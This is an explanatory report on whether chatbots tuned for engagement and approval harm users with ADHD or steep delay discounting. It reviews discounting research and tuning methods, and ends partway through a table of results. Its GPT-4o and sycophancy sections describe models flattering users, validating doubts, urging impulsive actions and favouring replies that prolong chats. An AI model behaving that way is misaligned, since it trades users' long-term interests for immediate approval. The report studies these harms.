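# Engagement-Optimized Chatbots and Users with ADHD or High Impulsivity

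## What is the concern, and what do delay discounting, impulsivity and ADHD mean?

Engagement-optimized chatbots are conversational AI systems that developers train or adjust so that people use them more or like their answers more. Developers can use two kinds of signal to do this. Engagement signals measure how much people use the product, such as conversation length and how often people return. Approval signals record a user's or rater's immediate judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Neither measures whether the answer has helped the user a month later.

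Some people give later rewards and costs much less weight than others do. Delay discounting is the psychological term for how a reward loses value to a person as the wait for it grows. On average, it is steeper in people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and in people with addictions. The worry is that a chatbot tuned to please users immediately will keep these users chatting longest and harm them most. Suppose someone sits down at eleven at night to outline a report due in the morning. The chatbot supplies the outline and then offers an interesting tangent. Each further reply is a small reward that arrives within seconds, while the finished report and a night's sleep are worth more but come later.

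Put that way, the worry runs several claims together. Separated, they form a chain of four links:

1. Developers tune assistants on engagement or approval signals.
2. This tuning favours what pleases the user now over what helps the user later.
3. Steep discounters, the people whose valuations fall fastest with delay, respond to such assistants more strongly than others do.
4. Steep discounters suffer more harm as a result.

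Each link in the chain needs its own kind of evidence. Developers' documents and training papers are evidence of how they tune assistants. Finding out what the tuning favours requires comparing models' responses to the same requests before and after it. Only a study that measures discounting in users can show that steep discounters respond more strongly, and only one that follows sleep, grades, work or money over time can show harm. The conclusion also depends on which link fails. If the tuning favours the present but steep discounters respond like everyone else, engagement tuning is a problem for all users. If steep discounters use assistants more, but mainly because the assistants help them plan and finish things, the heavy use is a benefit.

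"Disproportionately exploited" can also mean three things. First, the same design may have a larger effect on some users. For example, a closing question that adds five minutes to most conversations may add twenty to theirs. Second, the same amount of use may harm them more. A student who already misses deadlines can lose more from an hour's chat than a classmate who has the evening free. Third, the system may behave differently with users it has identified as susceptible. This is targeting, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others, so a finding that users with ADHD chat no longer than other people would not show whether the chatting harms them more.

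### Delay discounting

Researchers usually describe delay discounting with a short formula, which Luken, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, set out as follows:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the later reward, D is the delay before it comes, and V is what the reward is worth to the person today. The discount rate, k, measures how fast that value falls with delay. A person with a high k is a steep discounter, whether or not they have a diagnosis.

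Suppose someone can have 60 dollars now or 100 dollars in 10 days. If their discount rate, k, is 0.1 per day, the later sum is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 10), or 50 dollars, to them now, so they take the 60. Someone with a k of 0.01 waits, because the later sum is worth about 91 dollars to them. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the person with the higher k also chooses the 100 dollars, which is now worth 20 dollars to them, while the 60 is worth 15.

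| What each sum is worth today, in dollars | 60 now | 100 in 10 days | 60 in 30 days | 100 in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with k = 0.1 per day | 60 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Person with k = 0.01 per day | 60 | 91 | 46 | 71 |

The steep discounter now prefers the 100 dollars, valuing them at 20 dollars against 15 for the 60 dollars. Only the delay to both rewards has changed. As the days pass, the two options become equal in value when the 60 dollars are five days away, and from then on the person prefers the smaller sum. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. An example is a person who sincerely plans on Monday to work on Friday evening, but does something else when the evening comes.

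The reversal depends on the shape of the curve. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* contrasts the hyperbolic formula above with an exponential one, V = Ae<sup>−kD</sup>. Under the exponential formula, an extra 30 days shrinks the value of both rewards by the same proportion, so even an extremely impatient person's preference between them would not reverse.

People reverse their preferences in real choices, and not only in choices about money. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which Read and Van Leeuwen asked people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for the following week. A week later, the same people chose again, this time for immediate eating. They picked the healthy snack more often when they chose in advance. The review also lists several later studies that challenge the hyperbolic account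 of such reversals, so the finding that value falls with delay is better supported than any exact equation for it.

Economists often model the same pattern as present bias, the extra weight a person gives to what happens now over everything later, using a parameter called β. A β of 1 means no bias, and a β of 0.7 cuts every later reward to 70 percent of what it would otherwise be worth. *It will be worth it, in the end* shows that this model and the hyperbolic one both predict preference reversals.

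Researchers measure k by asking people to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire usually has 27 of these choices, with various delays, and each answer narrows the range of possible values for k. For example, someone who takes 60 dollars now over 100 dollars in 10 days must have a k above about 0.067. A quicker method needs only five choices. Ikegami, Sorama and colleagues (2026) used it with Japanese students in *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*. The students first chose between 50,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in three weeks. The program then lengthened or shortened the delay after each answer to find the delay at which the larger sum had lost half its value. At that point 1 + kD equals 2, so k is one divided by the delay. A person who reaches it at 20 days has a k of 0.05.

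Discounting scores are stable enough over time to be called a trait, but circumstances may also affect them. Luken and colleagues had adults recruited through social media answer the team's two versions of the questions twice, about six months apart. Scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.71 for one version and 0.66 for the other, where 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same rank and spacing. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which discounting scores stayed level for the first few hours after people used alcohol or cannabis and peaked four to six hours after.

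Another limitation makes these results harder to apply to chatbots. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* points out that most human discounting tasks only describe rewards and delays in words, so participants never receive the rewards or wait through the delays. A chatbot's replies are real and come within seconds. A person with a high k for imaginary dollars over weeks may plausibly also overvalue the next reply, but that is a guess, because both the timescale and the reward are different.

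### Impulsivity and ADHD

People use the word "impulsivity" for several traits, including acting without forethought, difficulty stopping an action once it has begun, and delay discounting, the tendency to choose the sooner reward. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2020), in *Psychologists: Stop Using Term 'Impulsivity'*, reported that researchers have used the term for impatience, failure to stay on a task, risk taking and hair-trigger responses, although each works through different processes in the brain. A 2014 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors*, also suggested that impulsivity may not be a single trait.

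Different measures of impulsivity can be almost unrelated. In *Beyond the dual pathway model*, Sonuga-Barke, Bitsakou and Thompson (2010) tested children with ADHD, their siblings and unrelated children. The correlation between how quickly a child could cancel a button press and how often the child chose to wait for a larger reward was only 0.11 in size. Even questionnaires and behavioural tests of the same trait generally agree only weakly, according to *ADHD symptoms and problematic digital media use in emerging adults* (Todorovic, Baumer and Larsen, 2026). A finding that "impulsive" users spend longer with a chatbot is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies which trait it measured and how.

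ADHD is a condition of persistent inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity that interferes with daily life. Clinicians distinguish three presentations: predominantly inattentive, predominantly hyperactive and impulsive, and combined. So a person can have the diagnosis with few impulsive symptoms. Ikegami and colleagues report that ADHD affects about 3 to 7 percent of children and 2 to 3 percent of adults worldwide. They note that researchers now widely regard it as the far end of traits that vary continuously across the population. The diagnostic cutoff is in that sense a clinical convention, and people just short of it may share many of the same difficulties.

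In the early 1990s, the psychologist Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues first described delay aversion, a dislike of waiting itself, as an explanation of ADHD, according to *What would Karl Popper say?*. The paper sums up the idea as children who "can wait but often don't want to". In 2002, Sonuga-Barke proposed a dual-pathway model, in which delay aversion and poor inhibitory control lead separately to the disorder, according to *Historical development of ADHD from 1753 to 2026*. Delay aversion often produces the same choice as steep discounting, but *What would Karl Popper say?* describes how the original experiment distinguished them. In one condition, the next trial began as soon as a child took the small immediate reward, so a child who kept taking it finished sooner. In the other, a pause followed the small reward, so every trial lasted equally long whatever the child chose. Delay aversion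 predicts that children with ADHD will favour the small reward only in the first condition, where it reduces waiting, whereas someone who simply discounts steeply should favour it in both.

In 2010 Sonuga-Barke and colleagues added timing to the theory, making it the triple-pathway model. They tested 71 children and adolescents with ADHD, 65 siblings without it and 50 unrelated controls on nine tasks, three for each pathway. In one inhibition task, participants had to cancel a button press when they heard a tone. In one reward and delay task, they chose between shooting one spaceship after 2 seconds for one point and waiting 30 seconds to shoot two for two points. In one timing task, they had to keep tapping to a beat after it had stopped.

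The results showed that inhibition and timing were distinct abilities. The delay tasks separated into two measures, how badly children coped with a forced wait and how readily they chose to wait for something better. The ADHD group did worse on all four measures. The gaps, in standard deviations (a measure of spread within a group), were d = 0.76 for inhibition, 0.67 for timing, 0.79 for coping with a forced wait and 0.51 for choosing to wait.

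The researchers also looked at individual children, counting a child as having a deficit if the child scored in the range of the worst tenth of the controls. Of the children with ADHD, 71 percent had a deficit on at least one pathway, and over 70 percent of these had only one. Deficits overlapped no more often than would be expected by chance. The researchers called the analysis exploratory, and all their patients had the combined presentation of ADHD. *Deficits in Cognitive Control, Timing and Reward Sensitivity Appear to be Dissociable* (de Zeeuw, Weusten and colleagues, 2012) reported a similar result using different tests on 57 people with ADHD and 83 without, aged 6 to 27. Of those with ADHD who had any deficit, 80 percent had just one. However, the study's reward test measured how much the prospect of a few cents sped up a response, not willingness to wait.

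Other evidence for the pathways is uneven. On inhibition, *Assessing Inhibitory Control Deficits in Adult ADHD* pooled 27 comparisons and found that adults with ADHD took longer to cancel an action, by about half a standard deviation. The meta-analysis *Altered Timing Abilities in ADHD* found a broad range of timing deficits. Evidence for the delay pathway is less consistent. In *Multiple deficits in ADHD*, children with the condition did worse than controls on every measure except two, one of which was delay aversion.

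Under this model, users with ADHD could have long chatbot sessions for at least three reasons. One person may value the next reply too highly relative to tomorrow's work. Another may decide to stop but find it hard to do so. A third may have trouble judging time and believe that twenty minutes have passed when it has been an hour and a half. Only the first reason is the mechanism in the four-link claim, and researchers could not distinguish the three from session lengths alone.

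### How much more steeply people with ADHD discount

Two meta-analyses have compared discounting in people with and without ADHD, and found gaps of similar size. Jackson and MacKillop (2016), in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Monetary Delay Discounting*, combined 25 comparisons covering 3,913 people and found that those with ADHD discounted money more steeply, by 0.43 of a standard deviation. The gap was 0.47 in participants under 18 and 0.40 in adults, a difference too small to show a real change with age. The gap also did not depend reliably on whether the money was real or hypothetical. Results were consistent across studies, and the researchers found little sign that journals had published only positive results.

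Marx, Hacker and colleagues (2021), in *ADHD and the Choice of Small Immediate Over Larger Delayed Rewards*, drew on 37 comparisons and 3,763 people, and separated two kinds of test. Fifteen comparisons used discounting tasks, which vary the amounts and delays to trace a curve, and the gap was again 0.43. The other 22 used simple choice tasks, which repeat one choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. In these, the odds of choosing the small reward were 1.9 times as high for people with ADHD. If people without ADHD chose it 40 percent of the time, people with ADHD would choose it about 56 percent of the time.

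Marx and colleagues found that offering real rewards in the simple choice tasks almost doubled the odds ratio. They suggest that people with ADHD both dislike delay more than usual and find imaginary rewards unmotivating, so their full preference for immediate rewards shows only when the rewards are real. If so, questionnaires about hypothetical dollars may understate how strongly these users respond to an actual product. However, Jackson and MacKillop found no such difference between real and hypothetical rewards, though they looked only at discounting of money.

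The average may also hide differences between presentations of ADHD. Schulze, Coghill and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling ADHD's Presentation-Related Decision-Making*, pooled studies that reported results for each presentation separately. The correlation between having ADHD and making poorer decisions was 0.34 for the combined presentation, but only 0.09 for the inattentive and 0.10 for the hyperactive one. Each figure comes from seven or eight small studies, mostly of children. Only three of the studies measured discounting; the rest used gambling and guessing games. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Quick Delay Questionnaire (C-QDQ)* used a questionnaire to compare adults, and found that those with the inattentive presentation discounted future rewards about as much as those with the combined one. Both groups did so more than healthy adults, so it is too early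 to conclude that people with inattentive ADHD lack the trait.

Most of the adult evidence comes from patients. *Do ADHD Symptoms, Executive Function, and Study Strategies Predict Temporal Reward Discounting* notes that six of the seven adult studies it reviewed recruited through clinics, and that college students hardly appear in them. Ikegami and colleagues tested 63 students with no reported psychiatric history and found no direct correlation between discounting and ADHD traits. This null result is limited evidence against a link, because the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.34 or more. A gap of 0.43 standard deviations between two equally sized groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, which is below that threshold.

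A gap of 0.43 is moderate by the standards of psychology, and the two groups mostly overlap. If discounting in each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, the curves share about 83 percent of their area. A randomly chosen person with ADHD would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen person without it about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. About a third of people with ADHD would discount less steeply than the typical person without it.

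There are even more steep discounters without ADHD, because most people do not have ADHD. If a steep discounter is anyone who discounts as steeply as the steepest tenth of people without ADHD, then on the same bell curves about 20 percent of people with ADHD would qualify, twice the rate of everyone else. But among 1,000 adults, at a prevalence of 2.5 percent, that makes 5 steep discounters with ADHD and about 98 without. Some of the 98 will have other conditions, since Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021) observe in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* that steep discounting is common across substance use and psychiatric disorders. Others will have no diagnosis. A safeguard that switched on only for adults with ADHD would miss about 95 percent of the people whom the four-link claim describes.

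## How are chatbots tuned on engagement and approval?

The first link in the chain concerns what developers do, and several companies have described their methods in print. A chatbot starts as a language model that its developer has trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Such a model can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question, so the developer trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out how the company does this for ChatGPT:

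1. OpenAI trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, which people or existing models have written.
2. It gives the model a prompt and has it write responses.
3. It scores each response with several reward signals. These cover, among other things, whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

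Steps 2 to 4 make up what developers call reinforcement learning. The result depends on the weight given to each signal. Suppose someone asks a chatbot late at night whether to resign by email right away. One answer suggests waiting until morning, and scores 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 5 for how much users like it. Another praises the person's courage, and scores 6 and 9. If liking makes up a fifth of the total, the cautious answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If liking makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes answers of that kind more common even if nobody intended flattery.

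People cannot judge every response that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how they did this at Meta. Annotators compared two replies to the same message and chose the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a person would choose the first reply:

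P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r₁ − r₂)</sup>)

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises the chance to 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. The trained reward model can score any number of new replies, but it has learned only from which replies people preferred when they read them.

Approval signals come from these comparisons and from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. A developer can also make engagement a training target, so that replies score higher if they are likely to keep people chatting. Even a developer that leaves engagement out of training can still select for it by trying several finished versions on users and releasing the one that people use most.

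### Engagement as a training target

An early and explicit case came from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team took training labels from users' behaviour as a cheaper alternative to paid annotators. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent another message. The team trained a small reward model to predict this label. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each user message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from choosing among replies it could already write.

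The team compared users of this system with users of the same chatbot without the reward model. Conversations grew by up to 70 percent according to the paper's summary, but the largest gain in its detailed results is about 54 percent, from a test that also used a better chatbot. When the team delayed each reply by one second, conversations shrank by 3 percent.

A separate test followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and compared three versions of the reward model. One predicted whether the user would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third predicted both. Retention here means the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

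| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 users in 100 would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 percent gain raises that to 13. The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so conversation length and retention are different kinds of engagement. Long sessions and frequent returns may appeal to different weaknesses in users. Frequent returns may not involve a weakness at all, since people also go back to things that serve them well. All of the measures came from inside the app, and none could show whether the extra conversation benefited users.

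Meta has since used engagement on a far larger scale. Nie and colleagues worked on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and describe their models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Their main reward was a form of approval signal, in which annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Other models predicted what real users would do. The team tried five predictions and kept two: whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. The team found behavioural data too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it used these predictions to pick example replies for further training.

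Meta then tested each new model on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight models it released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, by up to 8.8 percent on a measure of breadth and 19.4 percent on a measure of depth. Meta therefore used engagement both to train the models and to decide which to release. The paper contrasts these social characters with general assistants, whose developers mainly aim for knowledge and accuracy, so it is not evidence that anyone trains a homework or coding assistant this way.

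Rewarding a chatbot for keeping conversations going favours whatever kinds of reply tend to accompany longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic. But a reward model trained on these logs to favour longer conversations would still give romantic replies high scores.

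There is also a reasonable case for training on engagement. The developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, tune it on the predicted chance that the user will return, along with welfare signals that limit how the tuning may raise that chance. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) argues that people have to come back in order to benefit. It also reports that heavier users of Ash improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, but this evidence is weakened by the possibility that people who feel better are more inclined to keep using the product. The argument also depends on the welfare signals detecting users who keep returning without getting better.

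### Engagement as a release test

Companies usually compare versions of a product by running an A/B test, in which they give each version to a random group of users and compare what the groups do. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) calls such experiments the "decision standard" for user engagement and describes how Meta prepares for them. Each test of Meta's conversational assistant takes seven days, and the company can test only a few of the versions that its teams would like to try. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. They had each candidate version respond at a chosen point in 4,832 stored conversations, scored the responses, and converted the differences in score into a forecast of the A/B result.

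In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the system never predicted a rise in engagement where it significantly fell, or a fall where it significantly rose. Meta uses the system to choose among saved versions of a model in training and among system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. Li and colleagues note that the classifier is not itself a training objective, so the model is not rewarded for responses that bring the user back, but predictions of whether users will return still help decide which versions reach them.

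Gains from this kind of selection can add up over repeated updates. Suppose a company trains five candidates for each update, and their return rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The best of the five averages about 1.2 percent above the mean. If each update builds on the last winner and keeps its gains, ten updates raise the return rate by about 12 percent without any engagement reward in training. The actual increase would be smaller because real tests are noisier and gains do not always carry over. The models would still change in the same direction as if they were trained on engagement, yet the company could truthfully deny training them to keep people chatting.

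### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure involved both kinds of signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI said it was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and "urging impulsive actions".

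OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's memory and its use of fresher data. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

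The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations that governed release tracked sycophancy. It also did well in a small A/B test. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the test users and released it, which it later called "the wrong call". It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

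For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Several candidate versions passed the intelligence and safety evaluations. In the A/B test that followed, users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees. OpenAI released that version even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it did too much to keep conversations going.

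According to these accounts, approval influenced how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, and engagement influenced which version it chose. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to maximise return visits.

The episode is suggestive but imperfect evidence for the second link, that tuning favours what pleases now over what helps later. It allows a before-and-after comparison, and OpenAI itself blamed short-term feedback. But the company published no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become, and because it made several changes together, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The version that OpenAI restored was not a neutral baseline either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included that one. It is also unclear how well the remedies worked at first.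 In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. In August OpenAI released a less validating default model.

OpenAI's admission about impulsive actions is the most relevant to impulsive users, but it describes the model's answers. OpenAI did not report who acted on them.

### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

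Approval tuning can produce sycophancy only if people reward it, which experiments can test. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, answers affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

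Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6 to 9 percent more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. But the replies also made them surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, so a thumbs-up would be a misleading signal. These preferences did not vary significantly with any personal trait tested, but the traits named, such as gender, agreeableness and use of AI, do not include impulsivity or delay discounting. The study recorded whether people intended to return, not whether they did, and it compared endorsement with criticism, without a neutral reply.

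In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views, and then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite objective advice.

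The same team also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, which is rare in this field. Participants with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day. Those with the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This is experimental evidence that, for users in general, a sycophantic style can feel good immediately and slightly lower social satisfaction later.

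The preference seems to have a limit. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same OpenAI model to discuss policy with or to get feedback on their emails. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The default version had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version still answered correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the default version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

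Participants nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. A developer who followed these ratings would therefore have a reason to avoid a blunt assistant but little reason to make the default more flattering. This fits the public reaction to GPT-4o in April 2025, when ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the model's flattery almost at once.

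Ibrahim's and Naveed's teams both set the chatbot's style through instructions, not by tuning it on ratings. Their results therefore show what users reward, but not how far tuning on those rewards would shift a model. The direction of the shift is fairly clear, but its size could differ a good deal between companies, depending on how much weight each gives to other signals.

### Company positions and incentives in late 2026

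OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A return visit can reasonably be taken as a sign of usefulness, but someone who opens the app each night instead of sleeping counts the same as someone who opens it each morning to plan the day. A company could also keep a promise not to maximise time spent and still choose its models by how many people come back the next day.

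At least one usage target has become public. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Faster answers or better coding would bring people back, but so would a warmer and more flattering tone.

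Use has grown since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have had it. By December 2026, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's counting method can count one person several times. This kind of growth could result from the product becoming more useful or more compelling.

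Advertising would strengthen the incentive to keep users chatting. When a subscriber on a flat monthly fee chats for an extra hour, the company uses more computing power and earns nothing more, except perhaps a renewal. With advertisements in the chat, each extra session is another chance to sell one. A California bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with the user, addresses both advertising and sycophancy. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June 2026 version would require operators to prevent these chatbots from facilitating product advertisements during chats with children. It would also require them to prevent excessively sycophantic responses. The bill defines "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement".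 The words "or effect" could cover a chatbot that became flattering through release tests alone, without anyone having trained it to flatter.

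## Why might engagement tuning affect steep discounters more?

A company that wants only to make its users happy can still build a chatbot they overuse, because it sees how long they chat but not whether they are later glad they did. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but much of the reasoning applies to chatbots if each reply counts as one item.

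### A user with two systems

The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the person actually wants. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After that, when an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 decides whether to continue only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

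Four quantities determine what happens:

- **p, moreishness:** the probability that an item appeals to system 1, as a potato chip makes people reach for another.
- **q, span:** the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested in more.
- **v̄, value:** what an average item is worth to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- **W, the outside option:** what the same time would be worth if the person spent it elsewhere.

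A session starts with a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and benefits the user by v̄ − W per item. Once system 2 has had enough, an unwanted part follows for as long as the items keep appealing to system 1. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives the expected session length, T, and the expected welfare, S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

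S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away, and S and T are both zero. The company observes T but not S. A rise in span increases both, while a rise in moreishness increases T and reduces S, so the company cannot tell from session length alone which has risen.

Applying the formulas to invented numbers shows why the effects might be unequal. Suppose two users each want five replies on average (q = 0.8), each reply is worth 2 (v̄ = 2), and they could instead spend the time on something worth 1 (W = 1). They differ only in the probability that a reply appeals to system 1, and each round of tuning raises that probability by 0.1 for both.

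| | Before tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less impulsive user: p | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Replies per session | 5.25 | 5.43 | 5.67 |
| Welfare per session | 4.75 | 4.57 | 4.33 |
| More impulsive user: p | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Replies per session | 7.33 | 9.00 | 0 (stays away) |
| Welfare per session | 2.67 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first round adds about nine times as many unwanted replies for the more impulsive user as for the less impulsive one, because p/(1 − p) grows faster as p approaches 1. The second round makes the more impulsive user quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

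Applying this model to steep discounters requires an extra assumption. The model contains no discount rate, and it treats moreishness mainly as a property of the content, although the paper notes that different people struggle with different things. More replies may plausibly appeal to system 1 in a steep discounter, but the model does not prove this. People do seem to differ widely in how much they overuse social media. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

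### When more engagement means less welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with no net benefit, because sessions keep getting longer as moreishness rises until the app is barely worth opening. If more moreish items are also more valuable, the user's welfare may rise at first before it falls, but maximising session length still reduces it to zero.

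They also prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over six turns would be an example of the second case, and it would waste a patient user's time too. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best thing a company can do for its users. An assistant that people use only to fix spreadsheets may come close to these conditions.

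These results assume that items come at random from a fixed mix, that past use does not create a habit, and that users can correctly estimate how much they will get from a visit. The fixed mix is a poor fit for chatbots, since each reply depends on what the user has just written. A feed also supplies the next item automatically, whereas a chatbot user has to type something. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts system 1, though previews of what is on offer can reactivate it. Chat is probably closer to this version, because typing a message gives the user a chance to stop, and a closing question from the chatbot may work like a preview.

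### Why ratings miss later costs

Approval signals have the same flaw as engagement signals because people give them at once. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, but the lost sleep comes the next morning and the unfinished work causes trouble later still. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of tracing a late outcome back to the replies that caused it. Suppose a student exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot in a week and fails an exam on Friday. Even a developer that knew the exam result could hardly tell which replies had contributed to it, whereas the next message or a rating gives immediate feedback on each reply. Anderson and colleagues still consider immediate preference a reasonable target for summarising, coding and looking things up, but they are concerned about advice on relationships, habits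 and long-term goals, where the pleasing answer and the useful one often differ.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading an immediate rating can be. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on a simulated customer's judgements. The customer judged conversations with one version as soon as they ended, and conversations with the other after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people each used one version to shop for something with a fixed requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

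| Version of the chatbot | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating in hindsight | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
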